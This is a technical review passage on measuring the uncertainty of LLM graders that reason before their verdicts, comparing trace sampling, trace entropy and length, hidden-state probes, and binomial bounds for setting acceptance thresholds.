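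The same grader might fail another proof in every trace, again with a confidence of 0.99. The two proofs would then be tied, although the grader's verdicts would often conflict across traces on the first and almost never on the second. Recalibration can't fix this, because it would still give both proofs the same confidence.

Sampling several reasoning traces would reveal uncertainty that a single trace hides, but only if the traces can vary. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, the grader should write the same trace every time and appear perfectly consistent. Asking for the verdict without any reasoning gives a more spread-out probability, but it comes from a different prompt and need not equal the average over traces. If every trace contains the same mistake, the traces will not disagree about the verdict, and sampling will not reveal the error.

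### Short explanations narrow the distribution

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared graders with and without a brief explanation before the judgement. The graders scored each answer alone from 1 to 9, scored two answers in one prompt, or chose the better of the two. The table gives the average standard deviation of the judgement on RewardBench, with every scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

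| Grader and task | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one answer | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o, scoring both | 0.042 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4o, choosing the better | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one answer | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring both | 0.054 | 0.106 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the better | 0.215 | 0.318 |

Explaining before the verdict reduced GPT-4o's spread for single answers from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. It also narrowed the distribution in all six cases on MT-Bench.

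Explaining before the verdict narrowed the distribution but lowered accuracy in both graders below, which suggests that the explanation had not settled real doubts. Accuracy here means how often the answer with the higher expected score was the one people preferred. For GPT-4o scoring single answers, it was 87.4% with the explanation and 88.0% without. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 72.7% with and 79.3% without. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss in the smaller graders to commitment to one reasoning trace.

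Removing the explanation helped Llama less when only the most likely score was used, improving its result from 69.6% to 72.2%. The rest of the distribution also carries information. Without an explanation, Llama's most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of the RewardBench pairs, but the expected score was higher for the preferred answer in 69% of those ties.

Operators shouldn't necessarily drop explanations. On scoring tasks, the graders did better without one in 30 of 40 comparisons, but the small graders did worse without one when choosing between two answers. Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% when it had to choose without explaining first. The experiment shows that explanations reduce the spread, but it didn't test whether a wide spread predicts an error.

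### A search for doubt in the verdict token

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether graders signal uncertainty when the evidence conflicts. The graders checked claims against evidence and could return "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". On 150 claims that the AVeriTeC fact-checking dataset labels as conflicting, the share of "supports" or "refutes" verdicts was 29% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 30% for Claude Sonnet 5, 48% for gpt-oss-120b and 21% for Mistral Small 4. The prompt for these runs explained "conflicting" at length and gave three examples of it. With a neutral description of the four labels, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

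One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older graders returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 across all 28 of its errors of this kind and 0.93 across its correct "supports" and "refutes" verdicts.

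Xu concludes that no tested threshold could remove these errors without also removing correct verdicts. The confidence figures still had some ranking value. A model that used them to predict which verdicts fell on conflicting claims had an AUROC of 0.69. Adding information about the evidence, such as whether another model had marked parts of it as mixed, raised the AUROC to 0.78.

The graders could often detect the conflict when asked about it separately. In a fresh conversation, Xu gave each grader the same claim and evidence and asked only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. They reported a conflict in only 8% and 12%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly. The other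 two graders failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, so their results on this question are weak evidence. A prompt about conflict draws attention to it, so these results don't prove that the same information was active when the grader chose its verdict.

One might expect a grader that nearly chose "conflicting" to give that label a noticeable probability at the verdict position. Xu tried to measure that probability in gpt-oss-120b in two ways.

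The first attempt restricted the answer to a single letter. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and fragments of continued text. The other three letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, which are probabilities of less than one in ten billion. The letter was also not always the first token.

The second attempt used the ordinary prompt and measured the probability of the verdict word inside the structured output, where the real alternatives are the other verdicts. The measurement worked as intended but was useless as a signal. Over 279 responses, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In the 57 responses where the grader wrongly took a side on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens. The required format puts a reasoning field before the verdict, so the output already contained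 the grader's conclusion before it reached the verdict word.

At least a fifth of these verdicts were therefore wrong by the dataset's labels, yet all had a confidence of at least 0.99998, so no practical confidence threshold could separate the wrong verdicts from the correct ones.

Xu had also run the same 279 cases through another provider's copy of gpt-oss-120b, with the same prompt and greedy decoding. The two runs returned different verdicts on 62 cases, or 22%. Small numerical differences between the systems could have changed the reasoning, which would illustrate the trace effect. Xu did not test this explanation, and the two copies may have differed in other ways. Whatever the cause, a token probability of 0.99998 does not mean that a rerun with another provider would almost always give the same verdict.

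Two reviewers independently labelled 20 of the claims, and they never both judged the same claim to be conflicting. Some of the answers counted as grader errors may therefore be defensible readings of the evidence.

### Higher accuracy with a worse top of the ranking

The collapse of confidence matters most to an operator who can tolerate very few mistakes. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested this on two yes/no grading tasks. In safety detection, the model classifies a user's prompt or a model's response as safe or unsafe. In hallucination detection, it checks whether an answer goes beyond the documents supplied with it.

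The researchers read each model's probabilities for the two labels after it wrote its reasoning and, in a separate run, without any reasoning. For the runs without reasoning, they gave models that reason by default an empty reasoning block, which makes them skip to the answer.

The main measure was recall at a 1% false-positive rate. A false positive is a safe text flagged as unsafe or a faithful answer flagged as a hallucination. The researchers raised the threshold until at most 1% of the harmless items were flagged, then measured the share of harmful items still flagged. Like coverage at a strict error limit, this measure depends heavily on the top of the confidence ranking.

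| Model and task | Accuracy, with / without reasoning | AUROC, with / without | Recall at 1% false positives, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for safety | 80.6% / 76.9% | 0.855 / 0.884 | 13.8% / 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6% / 80.4% | 0.858 / 0.872 | 8.1% / 31.7% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucinations | 83.0% / 71.9% | 0.876 / 0.843 | 35.4% / 46.5% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucinations | 85.8% / 81.4% | 0.921 / 0.889 | 39.2% / 51.8% |

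(The AUROC in this table measures how well the score separates harmful items from harmless ones, not right verdicts from wrong ones.)

Reasoning raised accuracy but lowered recall at the strict threshold in all four rows. In the two hallucination rows it also raised AUROC, so overall ranking can improve while the most confident verdicts become less trustworthy. The difference in recall shrinks as the allowed false-positive rate rises. At a 5% false-positive rate, Lynx-8B had a recall of 60.5% with reasoning and 59.0% without.

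A hypothetical example shows how accuracy and recall can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 safe texts, so the 1% limit allows ten false alarms. Without reasoning, a classifier flags 100 safe texts, but only ten of them score above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 meets the limit and still catches every unsafe text that scores higher. With reasoning, the classifier flags 50 safe texts, but 40 of them score above 0.99, and so do most unsafe texts. To meet the limit, the threshold must rise so far that it also excludes most correct detections.

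With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned Llama's scores in the experiment were below about 0.1 or above about 0.9, including its scores for many wrong verdicts. Without reasoning, many more scores were between about 0.3 and 0.7.

Chegini and colleagues also measured how the probability of "unsafe" changed during the reasoning, by cutting each trace off after every token and reading the probability at that point. For one harmless user prompt, a Llama model without the safety fine-tuning began at 9% and ended at 99%. The average over many false positives also rose steadily towards 100%.

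The average is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes only false positives, which by definition end with a high score. Unsafe texts that the model flagged correctly may well show the same rise. Comparing the two groups would show whether reasoning adds more confidence to errors than to correct verdicts.

Reasoning also corrected many errors. Llama-8B flagged 1,095 safe texts as unsafe when it did not reason first. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 others, leaving 453 false positives. On CovidQA, a set of questions about medical articles, reasoning improved even the strict measure, raising QwQ-32B's recall at 1% from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model had few false positives there to begin with, only 2.4% at the ordinary threshold. So reasoning can help a strict gate if it removes nearly all the false positives, but a modest reduction may not be enough.

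The prompt made some difference as well. When it told QwQ-32B to flag a text only if at least 90% certain, recall on ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts, rose from 21.5% to 40.1% with reasoning. Another reasoning model, K2-Think, improved from 35.9% to 55.0%. Recall without reasoning generally remained higher. (Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better than this change of prompt.)

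### Stated confidence behaves differently

All of these results use token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence from 0 to 100, and reasoning helped with that signal. The table shows average recall at 1% false positives over nine safety datasets, using the same prompt for both signals.

| Signal | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 16.8% | 30.6% |
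| Stated confidence | 15.5% | 10.0% |

The model states its confidence after reasoning, so doubts in the trace can lower the stated number even if the verdict token is nearly certain. That would explain why reasoning helps one signal and hurts the other, though the experiment doesn't establish it. The stated numbers were also coarse. Even with reasoning, so many texts shared the top value that recall was zero on four of the nine datasets.

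Most research on how reasoning affects stated confidence concerns models that answer questions. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same or related 32-billion-parameter bases. After answering, each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model's confidence scored better on every measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

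Better answers do not fully explain the gain. On TriviaQA, GLM-4 and its reasoning version GLM-Z1 had nearly the same accuracy, 81% and 82%. But GLM-Z1 had a calibration error of 0.029, compared with 0.084 for GLM-4, and an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.675. On NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 but still had better calibration and ranking.

The count of 33 may be slightly off. The paper's main results are identical for QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode in every column, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. This also makes it hard to rely on the paper's comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, which would otherwise be the cleanest test.

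Yoon and colleagues then tested which part of the trace made the difference by removing one element at a time from a distilled DeepSeek model's TriviaQA traces and asking for the confidence again.

| Trace | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
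| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking did the most damage, making calibration slightly worse than with no trace. A straight argument for one conclusion doesn't show what else the model might have concluded. Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but improved its ranking. It then used mainly two confidence levels, 95% and 65%, and its answers at 95% were usually right, which is enough for a gate.

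Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this exploratory style. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. A grading prompt could similarly require the best case for each verdict before the decision, although Yoon and colleagues did not test graders.

### More reasoning is a different question

Calibration in these reasoning models improved steadily as they worked through a trace. But when Yoon and colleagues added the word "Wait" to force the models past the trace's natural end, calibration did not reliably improve further.

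Longer reasoning can also harm calibration. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort and asked them to state their confidence. More effort improved accuracy and calibration on average across five sets of questions. But on SimpleQA, a hard test of factual recall, it barely raised accuracy and made calibration worse.

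Their results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, show how models can become both more confident and better calibrated. From low to high effort, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident at every level, then calibration error is average confidence minus accuracy, and average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, less than accuracy did. On SimpleQA, accuracy did not rise faster than confidence, so the extra confidence increased calibration error.

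Mei and colleagues then selected the questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Because all the answers are wrong, calibration error on these questions equals the model's average confidence. From low to high effort, calibration error, and therefore confidence in wrong answers, rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

This may not hurt abstention, because the model's confidence in correct answers may have risen even more. Mei and colleagues report calibration error but not AUROC, so the effect on ranking is unknown.

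*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also studies reasoning budgets but uses a different measure. Models were given statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports and asked to predict the confidence label, from "low" to "very high", that scientists had attached to each. Larger thinking budgets for Gemini 2.5 Flash led to worse and more overconfident predictions.

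"Overconfident" here means that the model predicted a higher level than the experts had assigned, such as "high" where they had written "medium". The study did not measure the model's confidence in those predictions, which may have been low. So this is an error in judging the evidence, closer to a grader giving scores that are too high than to one overstating how reliable its scores are.

Search helped far more than thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 48.7% of the statements without search and 89.3% with it. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that access to information matters more than depth of reasoning. But the statements come from published reports that print the label at the end of the sentence, so the model may have found some of the answers in those reports.

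### How far the conflict goes

Set side by side, the studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

| Study | Signal | What varied | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Stated confidence | Reasoning or ordinary model | Better calibration, usually better ranking |
| Chegini and colleagues | Stated confidence | Reasoning on or off | Better recall at a strict threshold |
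| Chegini and colleagues | Token probability | Reasoning on or off | Worse recall at a strict threshold, with exceptions |
| Mei and colleagues | Stated confidence | Amount of reasoning | Better calibration on average, worse where accuracy stalled |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Prediction of experts' confidence | Amount of reasoning | Worse predictions |

The effect of reasoning depends in large part on the choice of signal. When Chegini and colleagues changed only the signal, keeping the same model and texts, the effect reversed. This is the most direct evidence available, but it comes from one model.

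The amount of reasoning being compared also matters. Yoon and colleagues compared some reasoning with little or none, while Mei and colleagues compared a lot with less. Both results fit a pattern in which initial reasoning improves stated confidence and further reasoning helps only while it keeps leading to better answers.

The remaining disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. A model can solve some science problems by reasoning longer, but this won't help it recall a fact it never learned. Grading includes both kinds of work, since a grader may have to check a calculation on one item and know a date on the next. The only direct evidence on grading here is the study of student answers, in which changing GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort made almost no difference to the quality of its stated confidence. This may be because some rubric items, such as whether an answer mentions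 a certain concept, take little reasoning to check.

The age of the models limits these findings. The experiments on reasoning budgets used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which several newer generations have replaced. Xu's graders included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum where the interface allowed it. The study's token readings come from gpt-oss-120b alone. The argument about traces applies to any model that reasons before its verdict, but only measurements on a current grader can show how often its traces disagree and whether its stated confidence reflects that disagreement.

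## Measuring the uncertainty of a grader that reasons

A grader that reasons usually reaches its verdict in the reasoning trace, so the probability of the verdict token is a poor measure of how easily the verdict could have gone the other way. An operator can instead estimate this from several traces for the same item, the contents of one trace, the grader's internal activations, or a second score produced without reasoning.

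### Sampling several traces

The most direct approach is to run the grader several times and average over the traces. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, call their version chain-of-thought entropy. Their grader reads a mathematics problem, the solution so far and the next step, then decides whether that step contains an error. The method has three steps:

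1. Sample $n$ traces $r_1, \dots, r_n$, each ending in a verdict.
2. Read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the end of each trace and rescale them to add up to one.
3. Average these probabilities over the traces and compute the entropy of the average:

$$\bar p(v) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(v \mid x, r_i), \qquad s(x) = -\sum_v \bar p(v) \log \bar p(v).$$

If six of ten traces fail the student's proof described earlier, this recovers the full 0.97 bits of uncertainty.

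Counting the verdicts gives almost the same result here and needs no token probabilities. But if all ten traces return "fail", counting gives an entropy of zero. Averaging gives 0.08 bits if the token probabilities are 0.99 and 0.72 bits if they are 0.80, so it can still rank unanimous verdicts by uncertainty. Ye and colleagues found that counting did worse.

One study tested Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct on 1,152 solution steps that people had labelled. The verdict came from one run with little randomness, and the uncertainty signal came from ten runs with more randomness.

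| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought entropy | 0.680 |
| Similarity of the sampled outputs, first embedding model | 0.661 |
| Similarity of the sampled outputs, second embedding model | 0.616 |
| Entropy over the whole sampled text | 0.408 |
| P(True) | 0.329 |

The lead over the best embedding method is small, given that method's standard deviation of 0.029 in AUROC across five repetitions. P(True) has an AUROC of 0.329, so reversing its scores would give 0.671, nearly as high as the winner's.

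The grader was also poor at the task. It was right on 77.4% of the steps, but marking every step correct would have scored 88.9%, because few steps contained errors. Its accuracy and F1 together imply about 218 false alarms and 42 missed errors, so the AUROC mostly reflects how well the entropy detected false alarms.

Ye and colleagues also split the entropy into the uncertainty left at the verdict token and the disagreement between traces. The disagreement flagged errors almost as well as the total entropy, and better than the uncertainty at the token. We would expect this if most of the grader's uncertainty no longer shows at the verdict token once a trace is complete.

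With ten samples per step and an average of 7.7 steps per solution, checking one solution takes about 85 runs, including those that supply the verdicts. Ye and colleagues did not test other sample sizes, but simple probability can help estimate how many samples are needed. If 40% of a grader's traces would reach the other verdict, five samples all agree only 9% of the time. If 10% would, five samples all agree 59% of the time and ten all agree 35% of the time. Five samples are therefore enough to detect most near-even splits, but even ten often fail to include a rare opposing verdict.

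Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tried 5 to 30 samples with several graders. For most of them, voting was best calibrated with ten samples at moderate randomness, and further samples added little.

Reasoning may also make a grader repeat the same mistake in every trace, which drawing more samples cannot reveal. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, sampling eight answers to each question. In all ten combinations of model and question set, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on than with it off.

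These models were answering questions, not grading answers. Two wrong verdicts from a yes/no grader always match, so this result matters mainly for graders with more labels. The effect on ranking is more relevant. Reasoning lowered the AUROC of agreement between samples over four of the question sets, from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one, though agreement was still useful.

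### Signals inside one trace

The grader's reasoning trace may contain signs of uncertainty, and reading them takes no extra runs. The simplest sign is the length of the trace, since a model may write more when a case is difficult for it. Another is the entropy of the token probabilities, averaged over the trace.

Averaging token entropy over a whole trace can hide a short stretch where the grader is very uncertain. For example, a 1,000-token trace might have 950 tokens with an entropy of 0.1 and 50 consecutive tokens with an entropy of 2.0. Its average is 0.195, the same as for a trace with an entropy of 0.195 throughout. To find the least confident stretch, one can instead take the highest average over any 50-token window, which is 2.0 for the first trace and 0.195 for the second.

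*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) compared signals in the reasoning trace with entropy at the answer. Four models received the same 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object was in a photograph. The table shows each signal's AUROC for separating right from wrong "yes" answers.

| Model | Entropy at the answer | Average entropy in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, no reasoning | 0.899 | – |
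| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| InternVL3-8B, when it reasoned | 0.602 | 0.608 |

Answer entropy was an excellent uncertainty signal for the Qwen model without reasoning but useless for its reasoning counterpart. The reasoning trace still carried some information, and its length (0.710) was a slightly better signal than its entropy. GLM's answer entropy did not collapse, so the effect depends on how a model was trained.

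The comparison rests on only 34 wrong "yes" answers for the Qwen reasoning model, 35 for GLM and 17 for InternVL3, so chance alone could shift an AUROC by about 0.1. A harder set of visual questions, with 129 such errors, gives firmer evidence. On that set, the Qwen reasoning model had an AUROC of 0.662 for answer entropy and 0.764 for trace entropy.

Singal also pooled the two sets and got 0.786 for trace entropy, higher than on either set alone. The harder set has more errors and more uncertain traces, so part of that figure comes from telling the two sets apart.

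Singal then used trace length to decide which answers to withhold. On the photograph questions, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 93.8% at 62.7% coverage. Most of this gain came from excluding the 22% of responses that never reached a yes or no, which alone raised accuracy to 91.1%. Withholding the longest fifth of the remaining traces then removed about 30 of the 69 errors, compared with about 14 for a random fifth. The model without reasoning was right 96.7% of the time at nearly the same coverage when its answer entropy determined which answers to withhold.

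Some errors had short, low-entropy traces. Of the 34 wrong "yes" answers, 11 had a trace entropy below the median for correct ones, so a threshold strict enough to catch them would also discard more than half of the correct "yes" answers.

### Trace length in answering and grading

Length predicts errors well for some answering models, but the one direct test on graders is discouraging.

| Study | Task | AUROC of trace length |
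|---|---|---|
| Althoubi | Answering open-ended mathematics questions | 0.76–0.97 |
| Althoubi | Answering multiple-choice questions | 0.52–0.80 |
| Singal | Answering questions about images | 0.63–0.69 |
| Qi and colleagues | Grading summaries and factual claims | 0.56–0.57 |

The last row comes from *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), which measured the written analyses of GPT-4.1-mini. A grader may write a long trace simply because it has many claims to check, which would weaken the link between length and doubt. Mathematics problems vary more in difficulty, and Althoubi found that length was just as informative in models without reasoning training.

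Even when a model is answering questions rather than grading, the length of its reasoning trace is an unreliable sign of whether a particular answer is correct. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four question sets, but the two sets of lengths overlapped heavily. The relationship also varies by model. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 93% for fairly short traces and fell to 44% for the longest tenth, while QwQ-32B's accuracy declined much less.

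A length threshold also transfers badly. In Althoubi's experiment, the AUROC of length fell by 0.08 to 0.22 from one mathematics set to the other four question sets. Counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" are affected by length. For one model, their AUROC dropped from 0.807 to 0.474 after Althoubi removed that effect.

The content of the trace may be more informative than its length. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that the share of steps in failed lines of reasoning predicted correctness better than length did across ten answering models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracked uncertainty from the start of a trace to its end. Average uncertainty fell in both correct and incorrect traces, but the two averages differed at some points, and these differences predicted correctness in mathematics and logic.

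Most research on confidence within traces aims to improve voting between answers. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) weights each trace's vote by its confidence and can discard all but the most confident traces. Later tests found little benefit. With 128 traces per question, such methods barely changed the majority vote unless they discarded 90% of the traces (*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, 2026). Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set, and none significantly beat a plain majority vote.

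Local confidence may still be useful for abstention, since a low score may be a good reason to withhold a verdict even if it never changes which answer wins the vote. But none of these voting studies tested abstention, and none tested graders.

### Checking the trace against its verdict

Qi and colleagues built a confidence signal specifically for graders. Their grader splits a text into claims, checks each one against a source document, and then gives a yes/no verdict. A program extracts three main measures from the written analysis:

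- the share of intermediate conclusions that agree with the verdict;
- the share of claims on the majority side, such as 0.67 if two of three claims have support;
- the share of quotations that really appear in the source.

A logistic regression combines these with the trace's length and simple counts, such as the number of hedging words. Training it typically requires a few hundred verdicts already marked right or wrong, but no extra grading runs.

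With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the combined signal had an AUROC of 0.72 on news summaries, 0.74 on general factual claims and 0.91 on scientific claims. The verdict token's probability had AUROCs of 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51, respectively. That probability was above 0.999 for at least 99% of verdicts. For three open Qwen models, the combined signal's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.70.

Qi and colleagues, who work at the job site Indeed, tested the signal on three factual rubrics from the company. It flagged 18% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and caught 71% to 88% of its errors. They used the threshold that best separated errors from correct verdicts, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

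The first measure can penalise sound reasoning. If a text is acceptable only when every claim has support, one unsupported claim among ten justifies a "no", even though nine of the ten intermediate conclusions point towards "yes". The regression can only partly correct for this, because agreement is also low when a grader contradicts itself.

The method also misses errors when the grader's reasoning is coherent. For 59% of the errors on general factual claims, at least 80% of the intermediate conclusions agreed with the wrong verdict.

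A model can also learn to mark doubtful steps itself. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained an answering model to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning. The share of wrong answers accompanied by the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Using this method for grading would require retraining the grader.

### A linear probe on hidden states

Radharapu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether a grader's verdict was correct. The probe's input is a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents one token at one layer of the model.

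The procedure starts with an ordinary grading run that includes reasoning. The prompt asks the grader to mention any doubts in its trace. The probe then takes the hidden state $h$ of the last token at a middle layer and computes

$$c = w^\top h + b,$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the Brier score on verdicts already marked right or wrong. The grader itself doesn't change.

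Radharapu and colleagues trained the probe on 4,000 examples from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a collection of answer pairs. Half of the examples used human preferences, and the other half each had one objectively correct answer. They then tested the probe on two other collections, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table gives the expected calibration error for four of their eight graders. J1 is a family of models trained to reason as graders, and voting uses ten samples.

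| Grader | JudgeBench: stated / voting / probe | RewardBench: stated / voting / probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.145 / 0.224 / 0.077 | 0.045 / 0.041 / 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 / 0.198 / 0.059 | 0.027 / 0.035 / 0.106 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 / 0.182 / 0.074 | 0.078 / 0.031 / 0.140 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.127 / 0.100 / 0.126 | 0.019 / 0.028 / 0.192 |

On JudgeBench, the probe had a lower calibration error than both alternatives for seven of the eight graders, all but GPT-OSS-20B. It needs one grading run instead of the ten that voting needs, and the probe itself takes almost no compute.

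On RewardBench, the probe was worse than stated confidence for all eight graders because it was underconfident. The graders averaged 86% accuracy there and 67% on JudgeBench. Stated confidence is usually high, so it happens to match the graders' accuracy better on the easier set.

On JudgeBench, a constant confidence would be better calibrated than the probe. Llama 70B was right on roughly 66% of the PPE pairs and 64% of the JudgeBench pairs, so giving every JudgeBench verdict a confidence of 0.66 would produce a calibration error of about 0.02, compared with the probe's 0.077. The probe did learn more than an average, though. On RewardBench, the same constant would have a calibration error of about 0.23, while the probe's was 0.067.

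For abstention, ranking matters more. The probe's AUROC on JudgeBench ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven graders. It beat stated confidence for six of them, but by at most 0.02 for five of those six. An operator who only wants to rank verdicts might do nearly as well by asking the grader for its confidence.

A probe needs labeled examples of both right and wrong verdicts to learn which direction in the hidden states corresponds to a correct verdict. It also needs access to those hidden states, through either open weights or a provider that exposes them. Fine-tuning the grader can change the hidden states, so the probe may then need retraining.

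### Averaging scores with and without reasoning

Reasoning often improves verdicts but can leave right and wrong ones with nearly identical scores. Chegini and colleagues tried to keep the benefit by scoring each item twice, once with reasoning and once without, and averaging the two probabilities:

$$s(x) = \tfrac12\,\bigl(p_{\text{on}}(x) + p_{\text{off}}(x)\bigr).$$

Suppose a grader that reasons gives each of two answers a 0.999 probability of containing a hallucination, but only the first contains one. Without reasoning, the grader gives them 0.85 and 0.40. Averaging the two probabilities for each answer gives 0.92 and 0.70, so a threshold can separate them.

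Chegini and colleagues report that averaging the two modes, with and without reasoning, matched or beat the better mode across their hallucination datasets, for both accuracy and recall at a low false-positive rate. With QwQ-32B on CovidQA, averaging raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate to 79.2%, 8.6 percentage points above reasoning alone, the better single mode.

The second run takes little compute because it produces no reasoning trace. The method needs token probabilities and a grader that can work with or without reasoning, and it fails when the grader confidently makes the same mistake in both modes. Some providers expose token probabilities only when reasoning is switched off. In that case, the verdict could replace the reasoned score, which is usually close to 0 or 1, although Chegini and colleagues did not test this.

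### Requirements and weaknesses

Every method below needs some labelled items to set a threshold. The labels column covers only the labelled items needed to build the signal. Extra calls are calls beyond the ordinary grading run.

| Method | Access needed | Extra calls | Labels needed | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought entropy | Token probabilities, or only verdicts if counting | About 10 | None | Misses mistakes repeated in every trace |
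| Trace length | Trace or token count | None | None | Weak in the one test on graders; thresholds transfer badly |
| Token entropy in the trace | Token probabilities throughout the trace | None | None | Misses errors with confident traces; evidence from answering models only |
| Agreement between trace and verdict | Written analysis | None | Hundreds | Misses errors with coherent reasoning |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | None | 4,000 in the study | Ranks verdicts little better than stated confidence; underconfident on easy items |
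| Average with and without reasoning | Token probabilities in both modes | 1 short call | None | Misses mistakes shared by both modes |

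## Setting an acceptance threshold with an error guarantee

An operator with a few hundred labelled verdicts can try every threshold on them and keep the loosest one with at most 10% errors. With a threshold tuned this way, the error rate on new items exceeds the limit about half the time. Jung and colleagues tuned thresholds for GPT-4-turbo on 1,000 random splits of their data. The tuned threshold met its target on the held-out items in 47.5% of the splits for comparisons of summaries (TL;DR), and in 54.4% and 56.5% for two sets of chatbot answers (ChatArena and Auto-J).

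Part of the problem is chance. If 12% of the verdicts a threshold accepts are wrong, a sample of 100 accepted verdicts will still contain ten or fewer errors about a third of the time. Searching over thresholds makes this worse, because keeping the laxest one that passes favours thresholds whose error rate in the sample was low by chance.

Using the target agreement rate as the confidence threshold is no better. On ChatArena, accepting every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.85 reached 85% agreement with people in 0.1% of the splits. A safer threshold needs a margin between the error rate in the sample and the maximum allowed error rate, and the binomial distribution determines the size of that margin.

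### An upper bound on the error rate

Suppose a threshold accepts $n$ verdicts from a labelled sample and $k$ of them are wrong. (Papers call this sample the calibration set, although its job here is to set the threshold.) If the true error rate among accepted verdicts were $R$, the number of errors would follow a binomial distribution. Any $R$ that would produce $k$ or fewer errors less than 5% of the time is implausibly high. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934, is the largest $R$ that survives this test:

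$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance of failure the operator will tolerate. In this example it is 5%, so the true error rate is at most $R^+$ with 95% confidence.

If the true error rate were 10%, the probability of 28 correct verdicts in a row would be $0.9^{28}$ = 5.2%. For 29 in a row it would be 4.7%, which is below 5%, so certifying a 10% limit at 95% confidence takes at least 29 accepted verdicts with no errors. The table gives the smallest number of accepted verdicts needed to certify each limit at 95% confidence.

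| Errors among accepted verdicts | To certify 10% | To certify 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 |

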